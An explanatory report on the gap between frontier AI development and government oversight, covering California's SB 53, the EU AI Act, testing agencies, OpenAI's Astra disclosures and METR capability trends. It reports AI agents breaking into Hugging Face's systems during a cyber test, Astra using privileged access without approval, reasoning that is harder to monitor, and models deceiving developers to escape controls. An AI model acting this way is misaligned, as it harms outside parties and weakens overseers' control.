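# Frontier AI Developers and Governments: Transparency, Coordination and Whether Development Outruns Rule-Making

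## What developers know and what governments need to know

Frontier models are among the most capable AI models at a given time, and few companies train them. In the United States these frontier developers are mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Microsoft, Meta and xAI; in China they include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Since 2023 governments have tried to oversee these companies, at first by asking for promises and later by passing laws.

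Governments are at a disadvantage because they know less about a model than the company that trained it. The company has run the tests, read the logs and seen what went wrong during development. Officials know only what the company tells them and what they can learn by using the finished product. This difference in knowledge about a developer's models and practices is called the transparency gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, lists training data, safety problems during development and internal test results among the things that developers know and outsiders don't. It treats this gap as separate from a deeper problem, which is that the science is immature and some important facts about a model are unknown even to its developer. So even complete disclosure would only tell a government what the developer knows, which is sometimes limited.

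### The public bodies

Two of the government bodies that deal with frontier developers test AI models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models under agreements with their developers. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports the newest agreements, from May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated the terms to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is part of the Cabinet Office and aims to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. The two sometimes work together, as in their July 2026 assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

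According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has sole authority to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and can demand information, run its own evaluations and impose sanctions. It began using those enforcement powers only on August 2, 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

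California's Office of Emergency Services is the odd one out, an agency better known for wildfires and earthquakes. Under a 2025 state law, SB 53, it receives two kinds of confidential filing, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes: reports of critical safety incidents, and periodic summaries of the catastrophic risks that developers see in their own internal use of their models. The law reaches any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a figure of the kind known as a compute threshold. Its heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. (AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), from an archive of AI legislation, has the full text.)

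### One model, from training to release

OpenAI published an unusual amount about GPT-6 Astra while the model was still unfinished, which makes it a good example to trace over its lifetime.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its Astra model. Under the company's safety framework, its published account of how it assesses and limits severe risks, a model is critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the tests had run "over the past few days" and that staff had reached their conclusion "last night". The disclosure was very fast and voluntary, but it did not include test scores. A White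 House official told Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay the release. If OpenAI had said nothing, outsiders would have had nothing to examine, because the model had not yet been released.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a second notice published on August 18, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the company's latest models intended for release. The pause came after OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also admitted that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and the largest training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools.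 A regulator would want to know about such a gap and could hardly have discovered it from outside.

By September 1 OpenAI had decided that Astra met the critical threshold, and *Path to Astra* (2026) gave some of the evidence. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of its ability to write attacks for known flaws. Staff worried that the model had seen those flaws in training, so they built a new test from 20 recent ones. While taking it, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. The post also disclosed that OpenAI had restarted its large paused training run four days earlier, on August 28.

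Developers learn different things from internal deployment, meaning use of a model inside the company, because they see how the model behaves when it does real work with real access. OpenAI required Astra to pass alignment tests (checks that it acts as intended) before staff could use it, then limited access for a while, with monitors that alert people who can stop a job. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanies the model, OpenAI also simulated Astra's use on its employees' coding tasks. Astra drew about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehavior than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, though it still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval. The public could read these findings on release day. Anthropic likewise ran an alignment assessment of Claude Mythos Preview before internal deployment and described it in that model's system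 card.

By default, outsiders see least while a model is used only inside the company that developed it. Under California's law, large developers must submit a summary of internal-use risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set. Astra went from first public warning to release in 27 days, so a quarterly summary could easily arrive after the model it covers is on sale. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes four categories of disclosure: the internal model's capabilities, how staff use it, the safeguards around it, and who governs it. The paper concedes that developers might treat this list as the most they need to disclose, and that openness about AI-driven research could intensify racing between companies, a risk it considers minimal. Without such disclosure, outsiders depend on leaks. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic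 and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. An official can learn from the article that some insiders are frightened, but cannot check whether they are right.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described the model's capabilities, its protections against misuse and at least one unflattering result, that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Outsiders could now try the model themselves, but they still relied on the company for most of the numbers. On September 22, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health test because it had set the test up wrongly. UK AISI had tested the model's monitorability before release, but cautioned that limited time had restricted the depth of its analysis. From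 release onward, the developer also learns about misuse by watching traffic that only it can see.

Nearly all of this comes from OpenAI itself, and Astra is probably a favorable case. The usual commitment is weaker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Google DeepMind's framework half marks for sharing information with governments and industry peers, because it uses the words "may" and "aim to".

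### Three complaints that people run together

The claim that governments cannot keep up with AI usually combines three claims. The first is that there is a transparency gap between developers and governments. The second is that there is a coordination gap, meaning that they lack agreed channels and plans for acting together on a risk. The third, known as the pacing problem, is that a technology changes faster than the law that governs it.

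Suppose a developer finds that its new model can break into the control software of water plants. More disclosure would fix only the first of three problems that could follow. First, officials might never hear of the finding, even though an emergency hotline exists and a law already forbids the release. Second, the developer might send over its results the same evening, under an adequate law, but nobody has settled who warns the water companies. Third, officials might have both the results and a rehearsed plan, but no rule that binds the next company with such a model, because the bill is in its second year of hearings.

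In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small set of government-approved partners, according to a single source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first such request to an American developer. The government knew a model was coming and had a concern about it, but was still building a process for acting on that concern. In August the problem was mostly one of coordination. Some companies that officials had briefed on a review framework still did not know how to engage the government or how long a review would take, Axios reported.

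The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for systems inside regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists clarity, simplicity and innovation as the aims of the amendments, so the stated reason for the delay was not ignorance of what the models can do.

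California has a law and a working portal, but it can still miss incidents. Under the statute's heading for loss of control, an event counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate heading covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. An escape that hurts nobody may therefore legally go unreported.

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes between the three activities in its title. Information sharing is continuous and involves exchanges in several directions. Incident reporting is one-way and notifies a public authority after an AI system has caused or nearly caused serious harm. Incident response means containing the damage. The slides caution against assuming that a duty to report can replace the capacity to respond.

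### What governments do with the information

A government first has to decide which developers to regulate. For that it needs fairly coarse facts, such as training computation and revenue, updated regularly because what counts as frontier AI changes. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to change the law's definitions.

To write a rule, officials need to know in more detail which dangers are real, which safeguards work and what those safeguards cost. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) calls the difficulty of acting without this knowledge an evidence dilemma. If officials act early, they may lock in policies that don't work, and if they wait, the harm may come before the rules do. The report's answer, like SB 53's, is to let companies design their own risk management, make them disclose the evidence behind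 it, and give public bodies the means to check it. The report is a guide to carrying out this approach, so it can be expected to favor it. Several contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the California agency that receives the filings.

Enforcement requires records specific enough to show whether a company did what it promised. Published summaries are rarely specific enough, which is why the AI Office's power to demand documents matters.

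*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that officials must know when to step in before catastrophically dangerous systems exist. It warns that without visibility into AI development, a company could train and release such a model without any official knowing it existed. At a minimum, it calls for mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, and for whistleblower protection. It acknowledges that current benchmarks often miss important capabilities, so a government could receive every score and still misjudge the danger.

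### How to tell whether the gap is widening

The gap widens when what developers know and governments need to know grows faster than what officials learn and can use. Nobody can measure this directly, but four partial measures come reasonably close.

The share of relevant facts disclosed is the most obvious measure and the most awkward, because only the developer knows the full set of facts. The practical substitute is to score each company against a fixed list of items drawn up by outsiders. Disclosures to the public and to governments also need separate counts, because governments may know more than the public record suggests. Developers' filings with California are exempt from the state's public records law, and the state's first yearly incident report, due in 2027, will not name the models involved, as Johnson (2025) notes. At the federal level, The Information's *Trump Administration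 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes officials declining to produce key documents on the voluntary testing scheme, despite an earlier agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

A government may also learn of an event only after a delay. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both periods start when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that takes four months to notice one and reports it the next day has met the deadline. It is therefore better to measure the delay from the event itself.

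The time to make a rule should be measured from its proposal to the day it takes effect. For SB 53, this was just under a year. Legislators introduced it on January 7, 2025, the governor signed it on September 29, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. A shorter time is not automatically better, because of the evidence dilemma, but if rules took longer to make while models kept changing within months, that would count as a widening gap between development and rule-making.

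The last measure is the number of staff able to use the information. The AI Office employs more than 125 people, including lawyers, economists and administrative assistants as well as technology specialists. If filings double without a matching increase in the number of people who can interpret them, the first measure improves but officials understand little more than before.

### Chronology

The idea that the public should get a summary and trusted governments a fuller account predates all of these laws. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which informed SB 53, identifies it in the voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024.

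| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary pledges to the White House |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park summit; UK launches its AI Safety Institute |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul |
| August 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force; OpenAI and Anthropic sign US testing agreements |
| February 2025 | UK institute becomes the AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI; California Report on Frontier AI Policy |
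| August 2025 | EU duties on general-purpose models begin |
| September 29, 2025 | California enacts SB 53 |
| January 1, 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI sign with CAISI; EU negotiators agree to amend the AI Act |
| June 2026 | Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 |
| August 2, 2026 | EU AI Office begins enforcement |
| August 7, 2026 | OpenAI's first notice on Astra |
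| September 3, 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| December 2, 2026 | EU ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual imagery takes effect |

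## Why rules might lag behind, and why some doubt it

The argument that governments cannot write rules for frontier AI in time has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The capabilities of frontier models change within months.
2. Major laws take years.
3. The facts that lawmakers need in order to write good rules sit with the developers.
4. Competition discourages developers from disclosing those facts.
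5. So rules come late, or they miss the danger.

Developers as well as their critics argue that rules lag behind AI development. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes Microsoft as saying that "the pace of AI development has outstripped the evolution of governance frameworks".

### The older ideas behind the argument

Before today's chatbots existed, legal scholars already worried that rules would lag behind technology. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) describes a pacing problem in which science and technology have sped up in recent decades while legal and ethical oversight has slowed. Either trend alone could open a gap. A legislature that works as fast as it did in 1990 will still fall behind a technology that has accelerated, and fixing its procedures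 will only partly help.

The Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), is older than the pacing problem and harder to solve. While a technology is young, society can change it easily but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Legislating faster would solve the pacing problem but not this one, because a parliament that acted early would still not know what to forbid. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives an example of a law that came too early. In 1992 the US Congress regulated home taping through the Audio Home Recording Act, and the personal computer made the act mostly obsolete almost at once.

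Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society" argued that much of the knowledge an economy runs on belongs to people on the spot, and that no central office could collect it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei applies this lesson to regulators, who he says often lack the information to judge complicated economic tradeoffs and so write rules that are both ineffective and burdensome. The argument applies only partly to frontier AI. Hayek was writing about knowledge scattered among millions of people, whereas one company holds the test results for a frontier model, and a law can require it to hand them over. The argument applies better to the effects of rules on a model's users, because nobody at OpenAI or in government knows what a given restriction would cost every hospital and software firm that uses the model.

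The evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting until harm may already be done, combines these worries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that AI changes quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly, and it attributes the dilemma to gaps in the science and to information that developers keep private. It adds that market failures and poor coordination would persist even with better evidence. Collingridge worried mainly that technologies become harder to change over time. The evidence dilemma adds the worry that laws do too, so a bad early rule does more harm than just wasting the time spent writing it.

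### How well the premises hold

The first premise is the safest, since hardly anyone disputes that frontier models improve within months. But speed alone doesn't make a law ineffective, just as a speed limit still works when cars get faster. Problems arise when a law's wording depends on a fact that the technology later changes, and AI law already has several examples.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not define general-purpose AI, because it addressed systems designed for specific purposes. Negotiators were still arguing over how to include models like GPT-4 in the last weeks of 2023, according to Tekla Emborg's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning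 model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Thresholds based on training computation have a similar weakness, because developers can now improve a model by giving it more computation when it answers, which those thresholds don't count.

The claim that laws take years fits comprehensive statutes and a gridlocked US Congress better than it fits governments in general. The EU took more than three years to go from the Commission's proposal to a law in force, and two more to begin enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. In 2023, Congress passed only 27 bills that became law, on all subjects combined. California, however, enacted SB 53 in less than a year. Governments can also act without legislating, as the White House did when it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

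Developers hold facts that governments lack, and outsiders can't recover those facts by repeating the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. But having the facts doesn't guarantee good rules. Amodei admits that Anthropic has repeatedly misjudged the rules it wrote for itself. He writes that when a company fixes a list of safety requirements for future models, requirements that hardly matter are likely to take up 95% of the compliance effort (presumably not a measured figure), while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. Anthropic could revise its list, but a legislature with the same information would probably have made similar mistakes and found them harder to undo.

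Competition may lead a company to keep information from rivals that it would still share with a government. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that developers of the most advanced models report their safety test results and security measures to it in confidence. None of the AI companies that the rule would have covered objected to the basic idea during the public comment period, though OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes. Winter and Bullock estimate that the rule would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, so the companies' reluctance was not what kept the information from officials.

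Competition seems to put more pressure on safeguards than on disclosure. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that some companies' safety frameworks let them weaken their protections if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered the judgments of 272 experts, who rated competitive dynamics and governance failure as severe risks, with a 14–17% chance of catastrophic outcomes under business as usual. Under these conditions, according to the study, a cautious developer loses ground and is tempted to push for weaker regulation. The experts' ratings are opinions rather than observations, but they are consistent with those companies' frameworks.

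The conclusion therefore holds best for a comprehensive statute that fixes technical terms for a danger nobody has yet seen. It is much weaker for a reporting duty or a power that an agency can adjust.

### When is transparency no longer enough?

Amodei accepts that early rules misfire, and he bases an argument about timing on this. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic expected that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously by itself, but it couldn't tell what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. Detailed legislation would probably have produced pointless compliance work and missed the worst dangers. So the company backed disclosure, on the theory that lawmakers would later use what developers revealed about their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents to write narrow, well-aimed rules. It supported SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and,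 in early 2026, SB 315 in Illinois.

By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were "clearly here". His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how much frontier AI could disrupt cybersecurity. He now wants regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with mandatory outside testing and government power to block a model's release. He would limit that power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. He worries that governments' early moves toward such regulation are at least a year behind the technology.

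Events departed from the sequence Anthropic had planned. If transparency laws were meant to supply the evidence for the next round of rules, the call for that round came before they could do so. SB 53 had been in force for about five months when Amodei wrote, and California's first yearly incident report isn't due until 2027. The evidence he leads with came from his company's work on its own model, not from anything a disclosure law had revealed.

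The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that much of what binding federal rules would rely on doesn't exist yet, including evaluation methods, ways to measure loss of control, and certified assessors. Building these will take years. Federal preemption, which displaces state laws, could come much sooner. If Congress enacts preemption first, the state laws will be gone before anything has replaced them.

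### Why companies and governments under-prepare

Disclosure and testing are mostly ways to prevent harm. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that developers and governments will keep under-preparing for cases where prevention fails, because of how the burdens and benefits of preparing are divided. A company that prepares for an emergency has to map out scenarios, keep staff on standby and commit in advance to slowing or narrowing its business, while most of the benefit goes to others. Staying vague also preserves a company's bargaining power with regulators and competitors.

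This example of the incentives uses invented figures because Mengesha gives none. Suppose five actors, such as two developers, a cloud provider, an electricity company and a government agency, can each draw up a response plan. Each plan costs its maker 3 and is worth 1 to each of the five, including the maker. The total benefit is 5, so the group is better off with the plan. But an actor that plans alone loses 2, because it spends 3 and gets back only 1. If all five plan, each spends 3 and receives 5, for a gain of 2.

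| Number of other actors that plan | Result for an actor that plans | Result for an actor that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |

Each actor does better by 2 if it leaves the planning to the others, whatever they do. All five reason this way and end up with nothing, although each could have had 2. Economists call this a public-goods problem, which arises whenever something costs more than it is worth to whoever provides it but less than it is worth to everyone together.

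Mengesha's remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of possible crises, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan for them, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would look for gaps and conflicting plans, and could restrict access to the filings. In the situation the table describes, sharing plans would achieve nothing by itself, because an actor that knows the others' plans still does better without one of its own. This is presumably why the proposal also includes incentives. Actors would post bonds and forfeit them if they failed to act on their own triggers, and good plans could earn lighter regulation or access to public contracts.

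Sharing plans helps more when the plans only work together. In a version of the example where five plans are worth 5 to each actor and four or fewer are worth nothing, an actor that plans gains 2 if all the others do and loses 3 if any doesn't. If *p* is the probability that all the others will plan, its expected result is 5*p* − 3, so planning is worthwhile only when *p* is above 60%. A registry could raise that probability. Mengesha cites climate experiments with a similar structure, in which players preferred to cooperate but their joint investment collapsed once they were unsure where the catastrophic threshold lay.

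Deciding which version is closer to reality takes evidence, and Mengesha's is mostly analogy with nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and critical infrastructure. The invented numbers are also the same for all five actors. A large developer might lose so much in a disaster that its plan would be worth more than 3 to itself, and it would then prepare without prompting. Mengesha also acknowledges that a registry could fill up with plans that nobody is able or willing to carry out.

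### Making law faster or more adaptable

A 2023 post on Verfassungsblog argued that if law is too slow for the technology, legislators can speed up the law or slow down the technology. It criticized European legislators for dismissing the second option.

The usual way to update a law faster is to let an agency amend parts of it. During the negotiations over the AI Act, the Commission asked for the power to change which uses counted as high-risk within a fixed list of areas, such as law enforcement. The European Parliament proposed letting the Commission change the areas as well. Under EU law, such changes take effect only if neither the Parliament nor the member states' Council objects, and either can revoke the power. This is quicker than passing a new law, but it lets officials make important decisions without elected politicians' active approval. In the United States, the Supreme Court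 has recently narrowed how much rule-making Congress can hand to agencies.

SB 1047 shows why legislators write rigid terms even when they know the drawbacks. Earlier versions of the bill had a definition that a regulator could have updated more easily. Winter and Bullock suggest that legislators probably added the $100 million figure to reassure startups that the law would never apply to them. If so, the figure helped the bill pass, even though it would have made the law outdated.

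Another approach attaches duties to companies instead of technologies. The AI Act attaches them to models, so it is often unclear whether a company that modifies an existing model has made a new one and must meet all the obligations that follow. A rule that applies to a developer as a whole avoids this problem, though it could miss a small firm with a very capable model. SB 53 combines the two approaches by using both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold.

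Legislators can also add a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless they renew it. This guards against outdated rules, but in a legislature that passes few laws, a good rule could lapse because nobody got around to renewing it.

Winter and Bullock's "radical optionality" is the most developed plan of this kind. They assume that AI as consequential as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years and that nobody knows what it will be able to do. They also assume that it will need some government oversight and that governments need years to build the capacity to provide it. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy rules for now and spend almost without limit on preparing. Their proposals include confidential reporting to federal agencies, protection for whistleblowers, better pay for government experts, and antitrust guidance so that developers can share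 safety information without fear of prosecution. They also want Congress to leave state AI laws alone until it has decided on a federal rule to replace them.

Critics might say that officials with new powers will find reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock concede the danger, so they leave out broader emergency powers. They cite the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic as an apparent abuse.

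A bigger weakness of the plan is that it tells governments to prepare but doesn't say what evidence should make them act. In April 2026 it argued that regulation should wait until the need is clear. Two months later, Amodei argued that the need was clear. The two sides agree on most of the preparatory measures but disagree on whether it is time for binding rules.

### Slowing development down

In July 2026 employees of the frontier developers asked for help with the other remedy, slowing development. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a short statement with 1,171 signatories at one count, among them Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools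 that would make a slowdown possible, because each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They don't ask for a slowdown now. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this problem, which has the same structure as the table above. Whoever slows down bears the disadvantage, while everyone shares the benefit. Axios also reports that, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the company helped shape the statement's wording, so the statement was not purely an employee initiative.

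In September Amodei went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for developers to slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. His plan has three steps. First, developers would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to doing immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support for this because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it.

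He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. Models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. Now, he argues, an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. He wants that time mainly for alignment research, and mentions public deliberation more briefly. The benefit for rule-making is less certain, because it depends on whether legislatures use the time and whether they get enough of it. Two years would have been ample for SB 53 but too short for the AI Act.

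In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building ever better AI), and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable". By then he was asking lawmakers to impose the slowdown, so Congress would have to pass the speed limits before the acceleration they are meant to prevent.

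### Objections

Some people think slow lawmaking is good. The US government's hands-off approach to the early internet now looks better than its law on home taping, and heavy regulation of nuclear power arguably kept dirtier fuels in use and caused many deaths through air pollution. Winter and Bullock find these examples persuasive but conclude only that delay is useful if officials learn something in the meantime and can act on it afterward. An unprepared government that panics is likely to regulate harshly and badly. Anyone who favors delaying substantive rules therefore has reason to support collecting information and hiring people now.

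Others doubt that speed is the obstacle. SB 1047 failed because it was vetoed after the legislature had passed it. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have introduced a bill to set up federal evaluations of advanced AI, which Washington has treated as a gesture with no serious chance of passing. The EU had already adopted high-risk rules and chose to postpone them. Lawmakers had enough time to write rules in all three cases. The best reply is that political will depends partly on information. Amodei recalls that most policymakers in 2023 saw AI as another consumer app, and people are generally bad at noticing exponential growth early. The International Energy Agency, for example, underestimated solar power for more than a decade. Even so, the objection is largely right about Congress, where better disclosure and quicker procedures would achieve little without a majority that wants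 to use them.

AI companies are also already subject to criminal law, and victims can sue them under tort and contract law. Libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer want governments to enforce these laws and otherwise rely on voluntary standards. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission with very different politics, has argued that the commission could enforce existing rules much more aggressively. The threat of a lawsuit encourages companies to take care in advance. But courts may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice when developers, app makers and users all played a part and the developer's risk management is not public. Existing law also does not prohibit some dangerous acts. For example, a company would probably break no law by releasing a model with Mythos Preview's hacking abilities to everyone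 without warning.

Dave Karpf complains that the companies asking for rules want rules that suit them. He notes that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower pace, and that Amodei wants the government to require competitors to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. O'Callahan (2026), who signed the employees' statement, answers such charges in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, saying that he knows some of the other signatories and believes they mean what they say. They may well be sincere, but this doesn't answer Karpf's argument, since Karpf grants that Amodei is sincere and thinks commercial ambition will skew the proposals anyway. Karpf thinks bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines.

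Karpf wants a stronger government role and less industry influence over how that role is designed, so his objection doesn't count against the claim that rules lag behind. But developers know the most about what rules are feasible, so a government will write worse rules if it refuses to listen to them, though relying on them may lead it to write rules in their favor. Independent expertise inside government would help with both problems.

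The last objection is that slowing down would let China take the lead. Amodei gives this as one of his reasons against stopping altogether, and he wants to keep export controls on advanced chips while seeking a safety agreement with Beijing. The success of this combination depends on how large the American lead is and whether each side can check what the other is doing. The objection has force against a unilateral slowdown but very little against confidential reporting, which would require a developer only to send an email every few months and needn't delay any models.

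## How fast AI changes compared with how fast law is made

Researchers have measured AI's rate of improvement in several ways, and the dates of laws are public record, so the two speeds can be compared more exactly than in the usual claim that models improve in months and laws take years. It is harder to tell whether any rule has gone out of date because of the difference.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the most cited measurement of AI progress. It pays skilled software engineers, machine learning specialists and security experts to work through a set of tasks, and times them. AI models then attempt the same tasks, normally six times each. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to how long a task takes a human. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of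 tasks a model can complete, not how long the model can run by itself. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

The leading time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, according to METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had estimated slower growth, with a doubling every 196.5 days since 2019 and every 131 days since the start of 2023. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January figures, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once developers were already spending a sizable share of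 their computation on reinforcement learning. The November figure does not show that slowdown yet.

(Going from 1 hour to 27 hours in 20 months works out at a doubling every 4.2 months, a little slower than 3.6. But the two ends of that comparison come from different sets of tasks, so it is only a rough check.)

The doubling time seems to be the most reliable part of METR's time horizon trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Measured human times are scarcest for the long tasks, which now matter most, and in January METR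 had them for only 5 of its 31 long tasks.

Doublings of the time horizon also don't all represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that, among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Counting back from a one-hour horizon in March 2025, we can estimate that the leading models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range between roughly mid-2023 and late 2024. The growth in those months probably looks more impressive than it was.

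The choice of tasks is a bigger problem for using the figure in an argument about law. Nearly all of them involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. METR has added some tasks that call for judgment, and models do worse on them. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, likewise found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically, which makes it easy to train models on them.

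*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such figures with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. Naam extrapolates METR's results using an index of benchmark scores and gets a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability for the best models in September 2026. This is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate for its internal work, which works out to about 12 minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. Some of the internal jobs may have been impossible for anyone, which would understate the models' ability, but that could hardly explain a gap of this size. AI is probably improving more slowly on messy work than METR's headline figure suggests.

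A time horizon doesn't measure danger. A model with a short horizon could still be dangerous if it gives good advice about growing a pathogen, and being able to debug a database for three days may not make a model a threat to anyone. METR's cybersecurity tasks come closest to something a regulator worries about, while its other tasks mostly show how much skilled work a model can take on.

### Price and efficiency

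Two other measurements are more directly relevant to who can obtain a given capability, which matters for laws that cover only the largest companies.

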